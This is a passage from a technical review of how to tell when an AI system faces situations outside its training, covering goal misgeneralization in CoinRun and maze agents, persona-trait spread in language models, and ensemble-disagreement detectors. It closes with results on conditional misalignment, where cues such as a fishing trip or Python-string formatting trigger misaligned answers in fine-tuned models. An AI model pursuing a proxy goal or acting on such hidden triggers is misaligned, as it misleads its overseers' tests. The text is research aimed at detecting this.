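| Case | Correlation between mirrored effects | Result of the ceiling test |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 0 | 0.71 |
| SFT (Hunter and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.77 |
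| Reinforcement learning (Hunter and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Average over all training (Liu and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Perfect symmetry | 1 | 1 |

In the two rows from Hunter and colleagues, the last column is calculated from the middle one, and in the row from Liu and colleagues, the middle column is calculated from the last. On this scale, the results for reinforcement learning and for the 66 values are nearly the same, while the result for SFT on traits differs. SFT can't be the whole reason for the difference, because half of Liu and colleagues' training runs used it, and even the lowest of their eight ceilings, 0.86, implies a mirrored correlation of about 0.48.

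Drift could explain part of the difference. If every kind of training raises claims of sentience, then the measured effect of training a model to cooperate on those claims will include that rise. The measured effect of training a model to claim sentience on its cooperation will instead include any drift in cooperation, which may go the other way. Strong drift therefore weakens symmetry even between closely related traits. The studies also used training sets of different sizes, with 50 examples in one and 5,000 for SFT in the other. One measured values that all describe ways of being a good assistant, while the other measured traits that include spite and narcissism. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

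A symmetric measure such as the cosine between persona vectors could still predict the spread of values better. Its best result is 0.45, and the highest score a symmetric measure could reach is nearly twice that. For traits taught by SFT, even an ideal symmetric measure would miss a good deal of the spread.

### The line between two domains

A model that has barely learned to give bad medical advice will probably not give much bad advice about anything else. To separate how much a model learns from how far the learning spreads, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe medical or sports advice, using many training settings. They measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in the training domain and in others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, training on legal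 or medical questions.

For any two domains, the results lay close to a straight line after a change of scale. The probit scale replaces a rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The line is then

probit(rate in the new domain) = α + β × probit(rate in the training domain)

The slope, β, measures how quickly the behaviour grows in the new domain as it grows in the training domain. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty for large parameters mostly moved a model along the same line. These changes reduced harm outside the training domain mainly by making the model learn less.

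The line was largely the same for different models, which again suggests that a developer can learn about one model by training others. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. One exception was the spread from sports to medicine, where one model had a slope of 0.16 and the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A forecast based on the others would have overestimated how quickly that model's unsafe medical advice increased.

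Domains don't have a fixed degree of similarity, because the slope between two of them changed with how the model was trained. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of domains they tested for unsafe advice.

For example, suppose both lines have α = −1. Both then give a rate of 16% for DIY when half of the medical answers are unsafe. When 98% are unsafe, the line for the first layers gives 62% and the line for the last layers gives 41%. The real lines can have different values of α, but the researchers likewise found that training only the last layers reduced the spread at the same level of learning, once the model had learned the behaviour well.

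The result also depended on the behaviour. For sycophancy, the choice of layers to train made little difference, and the rate in a new domain was about the same as in the training domain. A model that had learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about sport almost as often. Legal and sports questions are therefore nearly interchangeable for sycophancy, although medicine and DIY are only partly interchangeable for another behaviour. Any claim about how similar two domains are has to specify the behaviour and the layers trained.

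### Ranking risks and clearing situations

A Spearman correlation can be converted into how often a measure puts two randomly chosen cases in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. If predictions and outcomes together follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.05 gives the right order about 52% of the time, 0.45 about 65%, and 0.71 about 76%. The activation-based measures are therefore useful for deciding which effects to test first, and trying the training on another model is more useful.

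Declaring a case safe requires a stronger correlation. Suppose a developer uses a measure with a correlation of 0.45 to rank the roughly 3,200 effects of one value on another in one of Liu and colleagues' tables, then tests only the half ranked riskier. On the same assumption, the developer would leave about 18% of the most harmful tenth untested, or nearly 60 effects. With a correlation of 0.71, that would fall to about 4%, or 13 effects.

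Chen and colleagues' best forecaster has a similar limit. Failures emerged in about 22% of its test cases, and it was about 70% accurate on an equal mix of failures and successes. If it is equally accurate on both kinds, it would predict success in about 610 of 1,000 cases, and failures would emerge in 67 of those. Its predictions of success would therefore be useful but not a guarantee, since the risk of failure would fall from 22% to 11%.

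All of these figures are averages over many answers. The evidence is weaker for a single prompt, because a few random tokens changed the harmfulness of answers by tens of points while plain distance barely changed. The studies also graded what models wrote or chose in short tests, not what they did over a long task, so they are only indirect evidence about a model that competently pursues the wrong goal. A developer can reasonably use such measures to choose which values, traits or domains to examine first, but a low score is not a good reason to skip examining one where a mistake would be serious.

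## Similarity relative to a task

Measures based on a model's activations or training compare situations in respects that come from the model. Designers also know something about the task, such as that a CoinRun agent is meant to get the coin. Task-relative similarity uses that knowledge and counts a difference between two situations only if it is relevant to a stated goal.

### When every difference counts

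Standard probability theory has a way to compare two distributions without any knowledge of the task. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the distributions P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a harmless shift that makes this distance as large as possible. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. It then receives photographs in which that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects this change to stop the network from recognizing dogs. But the event "the top-left pixel is red" has probability 1 in training and 0 in use, so the total variation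 distance is 1, the same as if X-rays had replaced the photographs.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call a distance of this kind overly strict and propose a narrower one. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group of people's email and now has to work for a new user. A difference between the two sets of messages can cause errors only if some rule the filter might have learned responds to it. They therefore take a class of possible rules, pick any two of them, and compare how often the two disagree in training with how often they disagree in use. Let D be the largest gap for any pair. (Their own discrepancy is 2D.) Leaving aside sampling error, every rule in the class satisfies

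error in use ≤ error in training + D + λ

where λ is the lowest total error, in training and use combined, that any single rule in the class achieves. If λ is large, no rule suits both settings.

Suppose every message to the new user has an address line that never occurred in training. The total variation distance is then 1. But if the filter's possible rules only count words in the message body, a new address can't make two of them disagree, and D may be close to zero.

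This doesn't help with the red pixel, because a neural network can learn rules that use it. One possible rule is "dog", and another gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every new one, so D is 1. The first rule is right in both settings, so λ is 0. For a network that makes no errors in training, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which allows it to be wrong on every new photograph.

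The bound is correct, since the second rule would get every new photograph wrong. It is useless here because it has to hold for every rule in the class, including ones nobody expects a network to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that some further assumption is unavoidable. Suppose two tasks have opposite right answers on a set of inputs that occur in use but never in training, and the same right answers everywhere else. The training data are the same for both tasks, so a learner produces the same rule for both, and that rule can't be right for both on those inputs.

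### Matching only on the features in use

Aaronson and colleagues assume that rules are sparse, which means that each one depends on only a few features of the input. Suppose an input has n features, the true rule f uses at most k of them, and so does the learned rule h. Let A be the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and in use, then a learned rule that fits all the training examples will probably have an error of at most ε in use. The other features can change in any way at all. The number of training examples this requires is

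m ≥ C × (d + k log n) / ε × log(1/(δε))

Here C is a constant and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way once their k features are fixed, so it measures how flexible the rules are. A learner needs more examples if the rules are more flexible, if they use more features, or if it has to be more accurate. The k log n term accounts for the extra examples needed because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. Increasing n from a thousand features to a million only doubles this term.

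The proof relies on the fact that neither rule uses anything outside A, so whether they agree on an input depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same distribution in use as in training, the two rules disagree at the same rate as in training, and a standard theorem from 1989 limits that rate. For a network that recognizes dogs by their shape, the red pixel is outside A, so its change to yellow is harmless, even though total variation and D are both at their maximum.

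A has to include the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true rule, as a counterexample from Aaronson and colleagues shows. In it, the true rule is x₁ and the learned rule is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. x₂ was 0 throughout training and is 1 throughout use.

| Setting | x₁ | x₂ | Truth | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
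| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Use | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned rule is perfect in training and always wrong in use. Someone who compared the two settings only on x₁, the feature that determines the right answer, would find no difference.

Checking each feature separately isn't enough either. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a 50% chance of being 1 in both settings, but are always equal in training and always opposite in use. A learned rule that copies x₂ would again go from perfect to always wrong. The theorem gives no guarantee here because it requires the combinations of features to match.

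In CoinRun, the intended direction depends on where the coin is, while an agent that always heads right needs no feature to choose its direction, so A contains only the coin's position. The choice of direction should carry over to a new background, which leaves the coin's position unchanged, but the guarantee no longer applies if the coin moves. If an agent's play also depends on the background, as it evidently did for the agent that Lee and colleagues tested, the background belongs in A and changing it counts as a shift. This is a loose application, since the theorem concerns yes-or-no rules and independent examples, but it gives sensible answers.

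The match needn't be exact. Suppose every event that involves the features in A and has a probability of at least ε in use had at least r times that probability in training. The guarantee then needs about 1/r times as many examples as it would with an exact match. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of training levels and in every level in use, r is 0.02 and the agent needs slightly more than 50 times as many. If the coin never moves in training, r is 0 and no number of levels is enough. This fits the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, in which placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference.

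Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data. They trained a model on 81,451 Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 Texans. As they let the model use more of the 711 columns, its accuracy on Californians rose and then levelled off. Its accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 85.9% with more than 500. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. The effect is small, and the researchers compared columns one at a time without knowing which ones the true rule uses, so they present the result as an illustration of the theorem and not a test.

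### Sparsity and grue

Sparsity also offers an answer to Goodman's riddle about grue. Aaronson and colleagues describe each stone by two features, the time t and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the second feature, while the grue version, in which the colours swap after a certain date, uses both. A learner restricted to rules that use one feature can't learn the grue version, so it will predict that emeralds stay green.

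The learner's prediction depends on which features are basic, as with "grue" and "bleen". If we replace the feature "is an emerald" with one that swaps emeralds and sapphires after the date, the grue rule uses one feature and the green rule uses two, so the same learner would predict blue emeralds. Aaronson and colleagues accept this. The first ingredient of their account is that experience comes already divided into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds.

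A second version of the theorem weakens the requirement by letting rules depend on a few directions in the space of inputs. A direction is any weighted combination of features, so rotating the axes makes no difference. However, the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to n instead of log n. This version still doesn't deal with grue, because swapping emeralds and sapphires after a date is not a rotation.

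In CoinRun, sparsity would favour the wrong goal, always moving right, because that goal depends on no features and getting the coin depends on one. A preference for short programs might also favour the wrong goal.

### Deriving relevance from reward

Reinforcement learning has a similarity measure that needs no list of features, because the reward determines which differences matter. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) starts from a relation called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar, whatever they look like, if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states. But the relation is all or nothing, so even a tiny difference in one probability breaks it.

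Ferns and colleagues therefore turned the relation into a distance. In the form used in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), it is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ × W(s, s′, a) ]

R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. W is the distance between the states that may come next. If each action has one possible result, W is the distance between the two results. If chance plays a part, W is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the possible results from one state with those from the other. Since d depends on the distances between later states, the calculation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances settle.

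Two states are identical except that one has a coin one step ahead. The wall is more than one step away, and taking the coin doesn't end the level. If reaching either goal is worth 10, stepping forward earns the following rewards.

| Goal | With the coin | Without the coin | One-step difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the step, the coin is gone and the two states are the same, so the full distances are also 10 and 0. If the coin were five steps ahead and γ were 0.9, the distance under "get the coin" would be 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, and under "reach the wall" it would still be 0. In the real game, taking the coin ends the level before the character can reach the wall, so the states would also differ a little under "reach the wall".

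With the designers' own reward, this measure is unaffected by a change of wallpaper but changes when the coin is moved. Neither a pixel count nor total variation can make this distinction. But Ferns and colleagues assume a known environment with a given reward, and their formula doesn't depend on what an agent has learned. The distances are the same for an agent that runs past moved coins and for one that trained on scattered coins and collects them. The measure can therefore identify situations where the coin matters, but it can't identify which agents will ignore the coin.

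It is also hard to calculate. In the method of Ferns and colleagues, doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by more than 16, and a game with 4,096 pixels on the screen has an enormous number of states. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, found ways to approximate the distances in large environments without randomness. Castro also defined a version that depends on how a particular agent behaves. This version could hide misgeneralization, although it sounds better suited to studying it. An agent that always runs right earns nothing from a coin on a high ledge, so for that agent the distance between a level with the coin on the ledge and a level with no coin would be zero.

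*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) counts new environments as off-distribution only if they make the robot do its task worse, and tests for this statistically after a small number of trials. This method doesn't require anyone to specify which features matter. However, the robot must first perform badly in some of those trials, so the method doesn't help when a single failure would be serious. Chance successes can also hide a wrong goal, as with the agent that ran into 59% of the moved coins in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues.

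### What a measure has to deliver

A measure of similarity is useful to an agent in a new situation if the right action in a nearby situation is also reasonable in the new one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on local generalization, the assumption that using the mentor's action from another situation lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.05, that chance falls by at most 10 percentage points.

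Plaut and colleagues treat this as an assumption about the world, but it can also be used to judge a measure, which is good enough for the task if it makes the assumption true for a reasonably small L. The size of L matters because a probability can't fall by more than 1, so the assumption rules nothing out once L × distance reaches 1. A measure that needs an L of 1,000 supports borrowing only between situations less than 0.001 apart.

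A good measure of similarity is not sufficient for safety, because small risks add up. An agent that avoids disaster with a probability of 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. Plaut and colleagues prove that even where local generalization holds, an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a disaster. Their positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class simple enough to learn.

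Their algorithm doesn't need to know L or the features behind the distance, as long as some suitable encoding of situations exists. But the algorithm still has to compare situations, and those comparisons have to reflect such an encoding.

The bisimulation distance meets this specification if harm is measured as lost reward. Suppose a′ is the best action in s′. The best total reward available from s is at most d higher than the best available from s′, and taking a′ in s is at most d worse than taking it in s′. Taking a′ in s therefore loses at most 2d of reward compared with the best action there, so L is 2. In the coin example, an agent whose goal is to reach the wall loses nothing by acting the same way in both states, and the distance between them under that goal is zero. The guarantee holds only for the goal whose rewards were used to calculate the distance.

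### The features that the learned goal uses

Designers can supply the intended goal, and with it the features that the goal depends on. Checking those features is enough for the moved coin, because a check on the coin's position gives a warning. It isn't enough in general, because the set A in the sparsity theorem also contains the features that the learned rule uses, and when goal misgeneralization is the worry, nobody knows what those are. If designers knew that the agent had learned the intended goal, they could safely check the intended features alone, but they would have much less need of a warning.

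The training data don't determine the missing features either. As Aaronson and colleagues note, different rules that fit the same examples may carry over to different sets of situations. For example, some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents found the yellow line by its red channel and others by its green. If a red line replaces the yellow one, little changes for an agent that relies on red, but an agent that relies on green can no longer see the goal. A designer who wanted the agents to seek lines, and checked only where the line was, would notice no change for either agent.

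A cautious designer could require a match on every feature the learned rule might conceivably use. For a network that reads pixels, that means almost every feature of the image, so the measure becomes total variation again. The red pixel would set off an alarm, as would almost any other difference. Unless the designer compares a list of candidate goals, they have to narrow down which features the agent uses, and there are several ways to try.

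### Reading the features from the model

The most direct way to find out what a policy depends on is to look inside the model. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that learns a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In a small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava was always in the same place. Reading the tree was enough to predict that the agent would fail if the goal and lava moved, and it did get stuck when tested with random positions. A later tree solved the random levels and was still readable. Getting stuck is a milder failure than running competently past a coin, because the stuck agent has arguably lost its skill as well. But the tree did show what the policy depended on before anyone tested it.

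Most networks are harder to read than a small tree. Sparse autoencoders are meant to make them more readable by rewriting a network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. To judge such a method, researchers need a model whose relevant features they already know. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent moves objects into buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The agent has to infer from these responses which of two rules is in force. The board contains more information than the rule requires, so the experimenters can check whether the autoencoder separates the information the agent needs from the rest. An engineer with a suspect model can't make the same check, because they don't already know which features are relevant.

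*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for maps and plans in the activations of language models that navigate a simple environment. Comparing an agent's actions with its internal map, as well as with the true layout, distinguishes mistakes caused by a wrong map from mistakes caused by a wrong goal. For example, an agent might walk away from a coin because its map has the coin in the wrong place, or because coins play no part in its plan.

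Finding a feature in the activations doesn't prove that the learned rule uses it. The classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues trained represented birds well while relying heavily on the background. To show that a rule uses a feature, someone has to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the XOR example, a single change to x₂ exposes the problem, but another rule might respond to x₂ only when x₃ has changed as well. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 100 single changes to try, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If a feature was constant in training, changing it also takes the model off-distribution, so the experiment also tests how the model generalizes. Interpretability is most valuable for reducing the number of experiments, by suggesting which features to change first.

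### Varying the training situations

Designers can also change the training so that rules based on the wrong features stop working. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a small statistical model. An outcome Y equals its cause X plus random noise, and another quantity Z equals Y plus noise. The variance of X and the variance of the noise in Y are both E², and E differs between environments. The variance of the noise in Z is always 1. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X alone is 1 in every environment. The best multiplier for predicting Y from Z alone is 2E² / (2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E is 1, 0.89 when E is 2 and 0.95 when E is 3. Someone with data from all three environments can see that Z is an unstable predictor. Methods for finding invariant rules look for relationships that stay the same across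 environments, as the multiplier for X does.

If E were 1 in every training environment, the multiplier for Z would always be 0.67 and Z would look as stable as X. Zhao makes the general point that a shortcut looks invariant when the thing that would break it doesn't vary across environments. For example, the 100,000 CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used varied a great deal, but none of them separated the coin from the right-hand end.

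Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a way to use the rare levels that separate the goals better. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the intended and proxy goals conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward may never correct it. To avoid this, they trained agents on levels chosen for high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. The same agent's regret can be as high as 1 on the levels where the goals conflict, so the training concentrates on them. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

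They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, and mice given standard training went there wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the levels had it elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked with 1%. In a game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past results, which didn't indicate it well. The most advanced method calculated the best reward exactly, and it worked in every game even when the goals conflicted in only 0.001% of levels.

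This approach avoids the problem of unknown features better than interpretability does, because nobody has to know the proxy goal or identify in advance the levels where it conflicts with the intended goal. But it requires a reward that is correct in those levels and a source of levels that can produce them. When the underlying levels never put the two goals in conflict, the method succeeded only if its random edits could create levels that did. If a CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the end, someone would first have to think of moving the coin and change the generator.

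### Knowing the causes

Causal knowledge of a task helps designers decide what to vary in training. CoinRun's designers know that touching the coin causes the reward and that reaching the end of the level doesn't, so they have a good reason to train on levels that separate the two. But this knowledge is about the intended goal, which may differ from the goal the agent learns. The coin caused the reward on every training level, and the agent still learned to move right.

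Causal knowledge is more useful when designers can control a model's inputs. A rule can't use a feature that is missing from the inputs and can't be inferred from them. If designers limit the inputs to a known set of features, A must lie within that set, and a match on the whole set is enough for the sparsity theorem. In the census example, someone who thought that place of birth had no effect on income could remove the place-of-birth columns and stop worrying about how they differ between California and Texas.

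Hiding an input is harder when an agent has to find its way around. A delivery robot that might learn to go to doors instead of customers still has to see doors to avoid walking into them. Other inputs can also stand in for the hidden one, as when a person's language indicates where they were born. Hiding the end wall in CoinRun would probably change little, because an agent doesn't need to see the wall to keep moving right.

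## Disagreement among the goals that fit the training data

Designers who don't know which features a model relies on can list the goals it might have learned and compare what those goals recommend. Under this proposal, a situation is off-distribution for the model's values if and only if goals that fit the training data equally well recommend different actions in it.

"Get the coin" and "go right" are equally good fits for the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training. With a new background, both goals still call for running right. If the coin is on a ledge, the first calls for jumping up to it and the second for running on. If the coin is in a narrow passage that every route goes through, both goals again call for the same actions. Comparing the goals at each step shows that they first call for different actions when the character nears the ledge, before it has passed the coin,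 whereas the agent that Trinh and colleagues tested mostly asked for help at the far wall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly divided levels by whether they distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. The disagreement criterion extends this to any number of goals and doesn't require knowing which one is intended.

The list has to include goals that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one, not only those that fit equally well. The mice that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained in the standard way still went to the corner when a few percent of their training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The corner goal fitted those levels badly, so a rule requiring an equal fit would have dropped it from the list and given no warning.

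### Putting weights on the goals

Some goals on the list will be more plausible than others. Suppose goals with a total weight of p recommend one action, and the rest, with a weight of 1 − p, recommend another. Draw two goals at random according to their weights. The chance that the first recommends one action and the second the other is p(1 − p), and the reverse order is equally likely, so

P(the two goals disagree) = 2p(1 − p)

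When p is 0.9, this is 0.18. Its maximum is 0.5, when the weights are evenly split. With more than two actions, the chance is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights.

This score measures how much the training data leave undetermined, not how dangerous the situation is. The table gives both for a coin on a ledge.

| Weight on "get the coin" | Chance that two goals disagree | Chance that one goal runs past the coin |
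|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The safest row and the most dangerous one have the same disagreement score. The last column is more useful, but like task-relative measures, it requires the designer to state the intended goal. Neither column accounts for the stakes. A goal with a weight of 0.01 adds only about 0.02 to the score even if the best action under that goal is irreversible, so the threshold for a warning should be lower where a mistake can't be undone.

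### Learning several goals

Training the same network several times may not produce the different candidate goals, because every copy can learn the same proxy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al., 2022) instead trains one network with several outputs, or heads. All the heads must label the training examples correctly, but training pushes them towards different predictions on new, unlabelled examples. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) similarly aims to spread an ensemble of models over all the solutions that fit the training data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the idea to detect harmful shifts in the data. It trains classifiers to stay correct on the training data while disagreeing with given labels on new data. If they can disagree much more easily on the new data than on fresh data from the training source, the training data probably did not determine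 the correct answers for the new data.

Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to CoinRun in 2023 with an algorithm called ACE. After training on ordinary levels, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly going right, and received no reward. ACE compared recordings of the first 50 steps with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring picture for each, which supplies one bit of information. After the coin was chosen, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward.

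The agent with the human choice collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with about 59% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two rewards without a human choice, collected it in 65.42%. Unlike the standard agent, the agent with the human choice also turned back for a coin it had passed.

This is good evidence that the coin goal could be recovered, but it comes from only one game. The method produced two hypotheses, which happened to be the right number, and it had already been given levels where they conflict. The agent also missed more than a quarter of the coins, though lack of skill may explain some of the misses.

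Choosing among candidates takes little information if they often disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* proves that the best of N heads can be identified, with a chance of error of at most δ, from

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two heads. For two heads and a 5% chance of error, a difference of 0.5 requires about 35 labels, and a difference of 0.01 requires about 88,000. Having 100 heads instead of two less than doubles these numbers. Goals that rarely conflict are therefore expensive to tell apart with random labels, and it makes sense to ask people only about the cases where the candidates disagree.

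### Contrived goals

For any situation outside the training data, some goal fits the training data but disagrees with the other goals in that situation. For example, "get the coin, except on this new level, where you stand still" fits every training level, just as "all emeralds are grue" fits every emerald examined so far. If such goals count, every new situation is off-distribution.

Giving all goals equal weight doesn't help, because every new situation then gets the same disagreement score. Suppose n situations never occurred in training, and each allows two actions. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose one action per situation, and each corresponds to a contrived goal. In any single situation, half of these goals favor one action and half the other, so the disagreement score is 0.5. This holds for a new ordinary level, a new background and a moved coin alike, much as all pairs of objects are equally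 similar in the ugly duckling theorem.

Methods that train several heads to disagree run into this problem in practice, because a network can produce disagreement by learning made-up exceptions. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this artificial disagreement in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their version of ACE finds the new inputs on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those inputs only. This requires a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of new inputs on which the real candidates differ.

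The tests of ACE used six image and text datasets, each with two recognizable concepts that were perfectly correlated in training. When ACE assumed that the concepts would differ on 10% of new inputs, it beat the other methods if the true rate was 10% but got worse as the true rate rose. When it assumed 50%, it was best at true rates of 50% or more and poor below that. The two methods from 2022 have similar assumptions built in. *Agree to Disagree* worked best when the concepts differed on every new input, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* when they differed on half.

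So the designer has to assume how often the goals will conflict, which is part of what the detector is supposed to find out. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating this rate from the model's loss on held-out data, without new labels, which would reduce the problem. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already found that the earlier methods depend heavily on which unlabelled data they receive, and that adding more hypotheses doesn't fix this. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a way to diversify models without a separate set of new inputs, which matters because a detector should also warn about kinds of input nobody has collected yet.

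### Where the weights could come from

The obvious way to discount contrived goals is to give simpler goals more weight. Suppose a goal's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Picking out one level among a million takes about 20 bits, so a goal with an exception for that level gets about a millionth of the weight of the same goal without it. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can also remove a correct one. If "go right" is 10 bits shorter than "get the coin", it gets 1,024 times the weight, and the score for a moved coin falls to about 0.002. Description lengths also depend on the language used, which is the problem "grue" and "bleen" illustrate.

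Armstrong and colleagues expect an AI to select the simplest goal that fits its training. If they are right, simplicity weights predict the agent's behaviour well. The low score then means the agent will almost certainly run past the coin, so it would be a serious mistake to find it reassuring.

Another option is to weight each goal by how often training produces it. A designer could train 100 agents from different random seeds and watch what they do when the coin is moved. If 97 ran past it, the disagreement score would be only 0.06. The score would be higher for the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where agents that differed only in their seeds chose different objects. But to get the weights, the designer has to watch agents in the new situation, which means running the off-distribution tests that Brown and Young also needed. Those tests already show the designer that the agents ignore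 the coin, so the score is no longer useful.

People can also supply the weights by listing the goals they find natural and ignoring the rest. This works for CoinRun because both goals are ordinary. Daniels and colleagues rely on human judgement indirectly. Their method favours boundaries that run through gaps in the data, because they assume human concepts have such boundaries. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

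A language model can stand in for the person. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo how a simulated mouse behaved in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that this training could not distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. The researchers then had it compare pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and used its preferences to train the mouse further. They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear in training, and the mouse found cheese in new places more often for seven of them and about equally often for three. The method did not help when the region was so small that the two goals were indistinguishable, which is when a correction would be most valuable.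 GPT-4 also named other possible flaws in the training, which the researchers set aside but a tester who didn't already know the answer would have had to investigate.

Buckner's worry that networks may use patterns people don't notice applies again if we rely on human judgement, because people may give no weight to a goal that a network learns easily. A designer who can state the intended goal should therefore use human judgement only for that goal, and use the learner's tendencies to estimate how likely the agent is to depart from it, as in the last column of the table.

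### When the model's goal is missing from the list

The criterion can also fail in the opposite direction, when all the listed goals imply the same behavior but the model has learned a goal that nobody listed. Before Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, "go to the wall" reasonably described their agent's behavior. Suppose a designer had listed only "get the coin" and "go right", and a new level had a similar wall halfway along, with the coin beyond it at the right end. Both listed goals would require climbing over the wall, so there would be no warning, but an agent that had learned to reach walls would stop there.

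The maze agents that looked for a yellow line are a less obvious case. A designer might list "go to the line" and "go to the yellow object" as possible goals, then give an agent a choice between a yellow line and a white gem. An agent with either goal would go to the line. But an agent that detects the line by its green channel might go to the gem, because white has as much green as yellow does.

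Agreement is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the list is likely to include the model's goal. If a designer is 90% sure that it does, unanimous agreement still leaves up to a 10% chance that the model will do something else, and the criterion provides no way to calculate that 90%. Adding goals makes the list less likely to omit the model's goal, but each addition can create new disagreements, and a long enough list brings back the false alarms from contrived goals.

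### Cues that only the model treats as important

In the hardest cases, two situations are alike in everything the designers care about, but the model responds to a cue that differs between them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such cases in *Conditional misalignment*. They tried several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, and most of the resulting models gave harmless answers to the standard test questions. The researchers then added a cue from the harmful training data to the questions.

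| Training | Cue added to the question | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
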